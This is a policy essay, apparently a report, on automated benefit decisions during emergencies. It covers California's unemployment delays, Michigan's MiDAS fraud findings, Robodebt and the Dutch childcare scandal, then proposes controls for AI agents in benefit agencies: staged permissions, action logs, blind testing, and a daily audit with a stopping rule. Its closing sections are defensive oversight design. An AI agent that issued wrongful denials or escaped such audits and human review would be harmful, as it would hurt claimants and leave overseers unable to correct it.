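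In normal times, 15% to 20% of first payments in California took more than 21 days. The share rose to about 25% in the Great Recession and to between 30% and 50% in the pandemic, when about 5 million workers were paid late. If the state's Employment Development Department had kept its normal rate with the same number of claims, between 1.5 million and 3.3 million of those workers would still have been paid late. The surge in claims therefore accounts for much of the harm, and the higher rate of delay accounts for the rest.

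The new identity check can't explain the delays of spring and summer 2020, because California's contract with ID.me dates only from that September. Old technology explains some of the delays, but the Legislative Analyst's Office considers it secondary to EDD's policies and practices. States with modernised systems launched the new federal programmes one or two weeks sooner, a small gain compared with waits of several months. According to CalMatters, California had already paid the consulting firm Deloitte more than $152 million for projects that included a new EDD system, which faltered in the pandemic. EDD had missed federal standards for timely payment in many years since 2002.

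### MiDAS and the accusation of fraud

Michigan began using its automated fraud system, MiDAS, in October 2013, more than four years after the Great Recession ended. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't break the quarterly total down by week, the software divided it by 13 and assumed the worker had earned that amount every week.

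Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record wages of $500 in every week, so the person would seem to have hidden eight weeks of work. In such cases, the software sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, the system classified the case as deliberate fraud. It did the same if they ticked "I needed the money", even if they had also denied lying.

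The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. The state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so many questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their accounts.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early state review that reversed 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies that rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the completed review does not support this. That review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 49,910 people, some with several cases.

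| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| With an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

In most reversed cases, the agency still concluded that it had overpaid the claimant, but found that the claimant had not meant to cheat. Reviewers also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and some of those claimants may have committed fraud. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of accusations that the agency could not support. That is still a very serious failure, because fraud requires intent and the penalty was so high.

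The gap between 85% and 44% is some of the best evidence that automation itself did harm, although the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency may have sent stronger cases to investigators, which would also widen the gap. A contractor had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to accuse claimants of fraud, and that hesitation had presumably protected some honest people. But using investigators didn't solve the problem. In an interim review of the cases they had handled, the agency attributed 72% of reversals to the practice of averaging wages over a quarter, and an employee who applies a bad formula will reproduce many of its errors.

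Michigan stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015, 22 months after launch and four months after claimants sued. It finished its review two years later and began refunding $20.8 million. Compensation for lost homes and ruined credit took much longer. According to Legal News, the Michigan Supreme Court in 2019 limited the main state lawsuit to people whose money the agency first collected on or after March 9, 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement, shared by about 3,000 people, in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch.

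A separate federal case did less for claimants. The judge found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people due process, but refused to let them sue as a class because MiDAS had harmed them in different ways. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors, finding that they had not violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Robodebt and the same arithmetic

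Australia's Robodebt scheme made nearly the same mistake with annual income. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's account. The Department of Human Services compared the income benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period and charged the person for any resulting overpayment.

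Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that the formula would decide most cases. By January 2017, Robodebt had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

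The government claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. These figures don't give an error rate in the ordinary sense. The government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging because averaging could not lawfully prove a debt, but some of the people whose debts it cancelled did owe something.

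The inquiry did find that the scheme was rushed, though there was no emergency. A minister approved developing the idea on February 20, 2015, and officials had drafted a proposal for the cabinet by March 3. The department launched the full online scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. More time would have fixed some technical faults, such as income that the system counted twice, but probably not the central fault, which was averaging. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal left the warning out.

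Newspapers were reporting many false debts by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. During those years, tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging was the only basis for them. The department neither appealed those decisions nor changed its practice. Similarly, EDD lost thousands of procedural appeals without reconsidering its rule.

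### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harshest rule came from the law and how officials and courts interpreted it, while software helped choose whom to check. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and later asked for proof of their costs. Parents who couldn't document part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a risk-scoring model selected some applications for staff to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch.

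The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. That total doesn't measure the model's error rate, because the authority also investigated whole groups of parents by other means, and the all-or-nothing rule was ruinous for families however they were selected. A fairer model would have distributed the harm differently, but the rule would have been just as severe. The country's highest administrative court dropped its strict reading of the law in October 2019, about six years after the crackdown began. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, titled *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

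### Debt and fear of fraud

Budget pressure and fear of fraud can have many of the same effects as an emergency. Michigan cut state spending by $3 billion from 2009 to 2011, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that state auditors had found that mistakes and missed fraud at the office cost $260 million during a surge in recession claims. MiDAS was therefore partly a delayed result of an earlier emergency, which makes it a weaker test than its launch date suggests.

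The new system also brought in money. According to Kohl, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. That income gave officials little financial reason to look for false accusations, though it doesn't prove that they wanted them.

In Australia the pressure came mainly from a promise to save money. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, while the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny. The scheme cost about A$971 million to run and unwind, according to a passage of the commission's report that the minister Bill Shorten read out. The commission recommended that agencies document the data behind such savings estimates and give it to the finance department. In the Netherlands, fear of fraud played a larger part. The crackdown followed a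 public outcry in 2013 over Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch allowances.

The pandemic then pushed Michigan's agency into the opposite error. In April 2020 its leaders gave the governor's office a choice between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments. The agency overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). California made both errors within nine months. In the spring it paid people without asking them to certify their eligibility, and in December it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims flagged as possible fraud. Speed seems to increase whichever error officials worry about less at the time, so an agency that has just been embarrassed by fraud is likely to rush into refusing people.

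People study these cases because they went badly, so they are a biased sample. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. Their owners had abandoned 24, some within hours of the harm being discovered and others years later. A list like this can't show how often a carefully introduced system works well. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands show that serious harm doesn't require an emergency, but an emergency could still make it more likely.

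### Togo's Novissi

Togo managed to measure its errors during an emergency. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, which sent cash to people's mobile phones. Later that year it wanted to reach the rural poor but had no register of them. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how satellite images helped to find the poorest areas. A machine-learning model trained on answers to a telephone survey then estimated how poor each phone subscriber was from records of phone use.

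The researchers compared how many poor people each method would have missed, which they called exclusion errors. The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government was considering. If a geographic rule had missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, the phone model would have missed between 395 and 480. The phone model would have made 9% to 35% more errors than methods using a full social registry, but that comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such registry.

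The improvement was modest, and the programme still missed many poor people. The survey covered phone subscribers, so it couldn't fully measure the exclusion of people without phones, and survey answers are an imperfect measure of poverty. Novissi also had an easier task in one respect, because it gave out new money rather than cutting off a benefit that people were already using to pay rent. Still, Togo had fewer resources than any US state and took part in the kind of comparison that EDD never published for its fraud tools, which shows that measurement is possible in an emergency, even if it is harder.

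### How much to blame on the emergency

The emergency was the main cause of late payments in 2020. Claims rose far above what any agency had the staff to handle, and the delays began before the new tools arrived. The emergency was also the reason PUA relied on self-certification, which led to much of the fraud that gave states a reason to buy new fraud checks quickly.

The emergency explains much less about wrongful denials. California was already losing about half its appeals before the pandemic, and Michigan and Australia built worse decision rules without a comparable rush. EDD also had nine months to prepare a notice before December 2020. Automation added harm mainly by applying a bad rule to far more people, as when Robodebt replaced 20,000 reviews a year with 20,000 notices a week. The emergency gave the agency a reason to buy such tools and greatly increased the number of people they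 affected, but what happened to people whose claims were stopped depended largely on the agency's existing practices.

That division of blame is a judgement. US states could provide a firmer test, because they adopted identity checks at different times. Arizona's contract with ID.me dates from August 2020, while Oregon didn't extend its check to all new regular claims until September 2021. A researcher could use a method called difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes changed in each state after adoption with how they changed over the same months in states that had not yet adopted a check.

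Suppose the share of claimants paid on time falls from 60% to 50% in states that adopt a check in 2020, and from 60% to 56% in states that don't. The check would account for six percentage points of the fall. If the same calculation for states that adopted the check later, in calm conditions, gave only two points, the emergency would account for the other four. Researchers would still have to separate the effects of haste and overload, which they could do by comparing states that had similar numbers of claims per employee but differed in whether they had notices and a non-digital option ready before launch.

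The main difficulty is that states often bought checks because criminals were attacking them, so payments might have slowed even without the checks. The researcher would therefore need weekly counts of suspected fraud from before each purchase, the exact date of each check and the claims it covered. The study would also need to count people who failed a check or gave up, procedural denials, appeals and late payments, and to fully investigate a random sample of those who failed.

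A state could measure the effect of its own check more cleanly by introducing it in two stages, first for claimants whose Social Security numbers end in an odd digit and a month later for the rest. With 10,000 people in each group and about 70% normally paid on time, the state could reliably detect a difference of two percentage points in the share paid on time. If it tested the same check this way in a quiet month and again during a surge, it could see how much worse the check performs when claim volume is high.

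## Using AI agents in the next emergency

In the next emergency, agencies will be able to use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and take actions such as requesting records or changing a case file. An agent could read a claimant's letter, find the missing birth certificate among thousands of scanned documents and restart the payment. It could also deny benefits to thousands of people a day before a human has looked at their files.

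### What agencies were using in late 2026

Several American benefit agencies were using new AI tools by late 2026, but most of the documented tools do a single task and leave the decision to an employee. The table gives a partial list.

| Agency | What the tool does | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, unemployment | Adjudicates some matters and transcribes calls | Live | Software in some cases, staff in the rest |
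| Michigan, food benefits | Looks for mistakes before staff approve a case | Live | Staff |
| Nevada, food benefits | Gives cases a risk score | Live | Staff |
| West Virginia, food benefits | Runs the same scoring software as Nevada | Full use expected in early 2027 | Staff |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | Drafts rulings | In tests in March 2026, with launch planned within weeks | A referee |

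Kansas seems to have given software the most authority. Its labour department ran on 1970s technology when calls jumped from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day in the pandemic, and it later replaced the system in a 29-month project. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) presents the new system as part of a move to "agentic AI". But automatic adjudication can mean using fixed rules to approve simple claims, which is a modest step and hardly makes the software an agent. If the software also refuses claims, it is closer to Michigan's MiDAS.

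The three food benefit tools are for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food. David Knezek, an official at Michigan's health department, told senators in March that the state's tool, MiCARA, had made 17,500 case reviews in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Knezek also said that about 1,500 reviews had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 per review. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* attributes the same $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 per review. Neither account shows how many of the potential errors were real, and Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated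 applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

States are buying these tools under financial pressure that has some of the same effects as an emergency. Under a new federal law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. This rate includes overpayments and underpayments, but families who qualify and get nothing are counted only in a separate measure. For example, if a tool is unsure about 100 households and 80 of them qualify, approving them all adds 20 errors to the rate used to set the state's bill, while refusing them all adds none but leaves 80 eligible households without food benefits.

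Florida legislators approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's errors. Seven members of Congress wrote in August that they understood the need to "act urgently" but questioned relying on a technology with so little track record. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems states are buying as untested.

Federal examples have less to do with deciding claims. Kelley (2026), in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*, reported that the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to learn how its employees use more advanced tools and what a wider deployment would require. At the Social Security Administration, call routing and voice recognition handle 40% of calls to the national number, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The average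 time to answer fell from 28 minutes to 5.6 in two years. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't measure whether callers' problems were solved.

### How an agent differs from a fraud score

When an agency uses fraud scores, it decides in advance what happens to a claim that scores too high. An AI agent can choose its next action based on what it has just found, so an early mistake can affect all its later actions. Suppose it reads a fortnightly pay slip as a weekly one. It records twice the claimant's true income, calculates an overpayment, sends a demand for the money and adds a note that the claimant under-reported earnings. An employee who opens the file later finds a consistent record, because every entry comes from the same misreading.

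Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps on a case and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only 82% of cases without a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. An agent that checks its own work can do better. An agency should test whole cases from start to finish, because an agent can score well on each separate step and still get many cases wrong.

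The mistake can spread to other programmes. If the unemployment agency shares its records, the food and medical programmes may receive the doubled income figure, and both may cut the family's benefits. California's EDD had a simpler version of this problem when it froze debit cards in bulk but could release them only one at a time. An agency that lets an AI agent change case files needs a log of every change, a list of the systems that received it, and a tested way to reverse changes in bulk. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for people who build such tools, includes an accessible audit trail among its four principles.

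An update to an AI agent's underlying model can change every decision the agent makes afterwards. A new rule in a fraud score can do that too, but staff can read the rule and list the claims it affects. An updated agent might read handwritten dates differently or give less weight to claimants' explanations, and staff would find out only by testing it.

Caseworkers also make mistakes, but they make different ones, so a claimant whom one caseworker misunderstands may have better luck with another. An AI agent tends to repeat its mistake in every similar case. The one advantage is that staff who find the mistake can search for all the similar cases and correct them together.

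### The case for using agents

During the pandemic, claims rose much faster than agencies could hire. Nevada's went from a normal 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty. Suppose 40% of those needed manual work, as in California, at 15 minutes each. Handling them would have taken about 670 people working 30 hours a week. If an AI agent could have settled three-quarters of these cases by finding a document or recognising that a middle initial matched a middle name, the state would have needed about 170 people. It could not have hired the other 500 quickly, and they would have needed training, which took eight weeks in Kansas under the old system.

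Agents could also have prevented many of California's 3.4 million procedural denials by doing work that the fraud scores and identity checks of 2020 could not. Before each denial, an agent could have searched the scanned mail for the missing identity document and, if it wasn't there, called the claimant to explain in their own language what was missing.

Help for claimants may matter as much. Cressman describes tools that can, on their own, guide people through complex benefit applications and help them take action. *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (Hsu, 2026) reports on an app from the nonprofit Rasa Legal that helps people clear their records at an unprecedented pace. The law already entitled these people to a clean record, but many had never got through the paperwork. Unemployment claims have the same problem. A claimant's agent could track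 deadlines, explain notices, assemble documents and write appeals. It would help most with the steps that stopped so many people in 2020.

### When many claimants have agents

If applying and appealing become easy, more people will do both. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 potential cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of AI-linked surges in the number or complexity of requests to government. Its broad definition of an agent includes ordinary AI chatbots that can search the web.

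The researchers looked at the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. The researchers used further model calls to gather and review the evidence, and one of them made the final choices. Each case had to meet three conditions: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from officials or a reputable source attributing the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met all three.

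Officials themselves pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process by hand. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

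The study can't show how common such surges are or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The method is also more likely to detect AI-written text than the use of agents, because officials are more likely to notice a strange letter than an ordinary form that an agent filled in. None of the cases shows signs of agents completing whole applications, but this is weak evidence that claimants aren't using them.

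Governments can respond by discouraging requests or by handling more of them. Fees, compulsory appointments, limits on requests and closed online channels are the fastest responses, and they worked in earlier surges. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some submissions by internet address. But these measures often make access less fair, because they deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than others. Schmitz and colleagues base this finding on earlier research and precedent, and did not measure the effects of the responses in their own cases. The finding is still persuasive because it matches what happened in Oregon, where younger, low-paid and Spanish-speaking claimants were less likely to complete a new identity check.

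Charging people to apply for welfare is illegal in many places, so a benefit agency would probably add an identity check instead. Schmitz and colleagues list identity verification both as a barrier that governments have used to suppress demand and as a good way to prepare for a surge, because it lets an agency limit each person to one claim. A check can keep out thousands of automated duplicates, but it also rejects some honest people. An agency that plans to use one should set up an in-person option before the surge arrives.

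A surge in appeals can also be a useful warning. Only about 6% of the Californians with procedural denials appealed. If AI agents had raised that share to 30%, about a million people would have appealed, five times as many as in a normal year. The appeals board could not have kept up, but EDD would have found it much harder to ignore how many of its denials were wrong. The easiest way to shrink the queue would have been to stop issuing wrong denials.

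### Human review when staff are short

Agencies usually promise that a person will review what an AI system proposes. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called this "untenable" after staff cuts. Will reported that he wanted agents to do the work and then report back. He also wanted them to have minimal privileges and to be used only where the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously.

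Officials from other agencies at the same event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favoured keeping people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building central infrastructure for applying its policies and data rules to AI tools. The State Department trains new foreign service officers in how they may and may not use AI.

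These controls are sensible, but none of the officials was describing decisions about benefits. Restricting an agent's privileges can stop it from deleting a database, but doesn't help a claimant if the agent is still allowed to refuse claims. Monitoring a network for unusual traffic won't catch a wrongful denial, because the denial letter looks like any other.

Someone also has to run the controls. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that states are rapidly creating senior AI posts, but many of the people in them lack staff, funding and authority.

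*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, proposes that software may put cases in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, which it classifies as high-risk. *AllotNet*'s rule is a good starting point, but people whose cases go unreviewed don't get paid either. EDD's software did not formally reject the 1.1 million Californians flagged in December 2020, yet most of the honest claimants among them went weeks without money.

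A reviewer can also become too trusting. A referee must approve every ruling from Nevada's appeals tool, but state senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, shared his concern.

Rojas is right that thorough review takes a lot of people. If an agent proposes 5,000 refusals a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the agency needs about 210 employees reviewing for six hours a day. With 50 employees, each case would get less than four minutes, so real review is untenable if the agency keeps all 5,000 refusals. But it could instead limit refusals to the 1,200 a day that 50 people can review properly. It should then pay the other claimants while they wait, once it has confirmed their identity.

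### Contracts and tests before the emergency

An agency that wants to use agents in an emergency should begin by agreeing contracts and tests in advance. The IRS bought its identity checks without measurable goals and was still drafting those goals in 2026. A contract for an agent needs such goals and exit terms. It also needs terms that mattered less for identity checks, requiring the supplier to give notice before it changes the model, keep the previous version available, and record every action the agent takes.

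AI tools need to be tested before an emergency, because agencies won't have time once claims have risen tenfold. Nevada was still testing its appeals tool 19 months after approving the contract, by which time the agency had spent about $1.1 million of the planned $2.6 million. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. The agency also dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing because it did not deliver the promised benefits.

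One weakness in the comparison with 2020 is that AI models change quickly. An identity check bought that year did much the same job two years later, but an old test result may be for an AI model that nobody uses any more. The agency should keep the test cases and rerun them on the model it is about to use, which takes hours. If Congress creates a new programme, as it did with Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the old cases won't cover it. Staff would have to write a few hundred new cases, with correct answers, as soon as the law passed.

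### What the agent may do, and in what order

The agent should start with tasks that can't deny anyone benefits, such as sorting scanned documents, matching them to claims, listing what is missing and reminding people about it. The reason is the unopened mail in California's field offices. Handling it was simple work, but there was far too much of it, and people lost their benefits because of the delay.

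Someone still has to open and scan the mail before an agent can file it. Tasks that seem harmless can also cause harm indirectly. If the agent files a birth certificate under the wrong claim, the person who sent it may miss a deadline, just as a claimant can after a wrong answer from a chatbot. The agency should suspend denials for missing documents until staff have checked a sample of the agent's filing.

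Once the agent does this reliably, it can start to approve claims. It should begin with easy ones, where staff or an identity check has confirmed who the applicant is and the employer's records match the claim. Approvals should come before refusals because losing money to a mistaken approval is less harmful than a family losing its home after a mistaken refusal. Quick approvals would also clear the trivial mismatches that filled California's manual queue and free staff for harder cases.

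An agent that approves claims is vulnerable to fraud, as self-certification was in 2020. Criminals can submit slightly different claims until one succeeds, then copy it thousands of times. The agency can limit the damage by letting the agent release only the current week's benefit, checking a daily sample of approvals, and pausing approvals whenever many similar claims arrive together.

An agent should get permission to refuse claims last, if at all. Before then, it should spend several weeks recording which claims it would refuse, while staff decide the same claims without seeing its answers. Experienced reviewers should then grade both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. Staff make more mistakes than people tend to assume, as California's record on appeals before the pandemic shows. If the reviewers found that staff were wrong in 12% of refusals and the agent in 6%, permanently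 banning the agent from refusing claims would leave more people wrongly denied.

MiDAS, which made thousands of unsupported fraud findings, is the obvious warning against this step. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would be wrong, because it applied a crude formula and treated a failure to respond as fraud, while a modern agent could read a claimant's explanation. It is better evidence of how long an agency can leave a bad system running, a mistake agencies can make with any kind of software.

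### Staff who can take over

The agency also needs enough trained people to carry on if it has to switch the agent off. In the pandemic, California's hastily hired call-centre workers often couldn't help callers, and ID.me had too few employees for its video calls. A 2021 Kansas law requires the state's labour secretary to write a staffing plan for any substantial rise or fall in claims or inquiries, and the Kansas Department of Labor has one for 2026. Other states could do the same at almost no cost.

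Those fallbacks had to serve only people the software had failed. If an agent breaks down or fails an audit, its whole workload may return to staff at once, and no agency could afford enough reserve staff to handle it. The plan should specify which cases staff take first, such as people facing eviction, and which of the others will receive a provisional payment. Staff should also decide some ordinary claims by hand every week so that they don't forget how.

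Claimants' agents could also fill the fallback queue, because they can telephone all day at little cost. Giving each claimant one bookable appointment would protect the queue better than making everyone wait on hold, because an agent can stay on hold longer than a person can.

### A daily audit and a stopping rule

From the first day the agent can deny anyone, staff should investigate a random sample of its denials and stop it from issuing more if too many are wrong. Suppose an agent denies 5,000 people a day, 1,000 of them (20%) wrongly. Each day, staff fully investigate 100 denials chosen at random. If more than 10 are wrong, the agent loses its power to deny people.

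On average, staff would find 20 wrongful denials in the sample. The number would vary by chance, typically by about four in either direction, and the probability of finding 10 or fewer is about 0.6%. Staff would therefore almost certainly find a breach of the 10% limit on the first day.

| True share of denials that are wrong | Chance of a breach on any one day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 42% |
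| 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% |

Waiting for appeals would be far slower. If the first useful results came after 30 days, the agent would by then have wrongly denied 30,000 people, who would have missed more than $20 million in benefits at $330 a week. Even 30 days is optimistic, given how slowly California decides appeals. The results would also cover only the people who appealed, and they may differ from those who didn't.

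At two hours per case, the audit needs about 33 people a day, compared with 210 for a short review of every denial. Even an agency that has lost staff could realistically run it. But the audit protects people less, because someone whose wrongful denial isn't in the sample gets help only after the audit has exposed the general problem. An agency that has enough staff to review every denial should do that as well.

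Some investigations will take longer than a day, for example because a former employer doesn't answer the phone. If 15 of the 100 cases are open by evening, and staff count none of them as wrong, the chance of a breach is still more than 95%. If all the results took three days, about 3,000 people would lose benefits before the stop, which is bad but a tenth of the number under the appeals approach.

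The rule will sometimes stop a good system. At a true error rate of 5%, the chance of a breach is about 1% a day, but nearly 30% over 30 days. A false alarm does little harm if the agent loses only its power to refuse claims and keeps sorting documents and approving claims. Staff can then investigate another 300 denials. If the true rate is 5%, that larger sample will almost never exceed the limit, and the agent can resume refusing claims.

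After a real breach, the agency should reopen every denial made since the agent last passed an audit, including those outside the audit sample. In California's procedural denials and in Robodebt, a successful appeal corrected only that case and left the faulty rule in place.

A limit of 10% is generous, since an agent just under it would still wrongly deny nearly 500 people a day. An agency could choose 5% and pay for a larger sample. It also needs extra samples from groups that are likely to have trouble. If Spanish speakers received 5% of the denials and 40% of theirs were wrong, the overall error rate could still be about 5%, and the daily sample would include only about five of their denials.

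The pandemic comparison is least useful for defining an error. Many of California's denials depended on whether a document had arrived, which staff can check. An agent might also decide whether a worker had good cause to quit, and two experienced reviewers can disagree about that. The agency should have a second reviewer grade some of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the agent's reasoning. If the reviewers disagree in 15% of cases, a 10% stopping rule is of little use for such decisions, and the agent shouldn't make them.

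### An end date

Before an agency switches on an agent, it should set a date for the agent's emergency powers to expire. The pandemic exemption from the usual review of government forms had no expiry date, and the Labor Department was still relying on it in 2026. Most state agencies also kept their pandemic identity checks. Once fraud is rarer, a larger share of an agent's refusals could be wrong, even if the model hasn't changed.

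But the identity checks stayed partly because criminals kept attempting fraud, and some of the checks were better than what they replaced. An agent may also be worth keeping, and switching it off abruptly could bring back the delays if the agency had let experienced staff go. The expiry date should therefore apply to the agent's authority rather than the software. For example, its power to refuse claims could lapse automatically after six months, while it went on sorting documents and reminding people about them. To renew that power, a named official would have to publish the audit results, including an estimate of how many people the agent had wrongly refused, and sign the extension.
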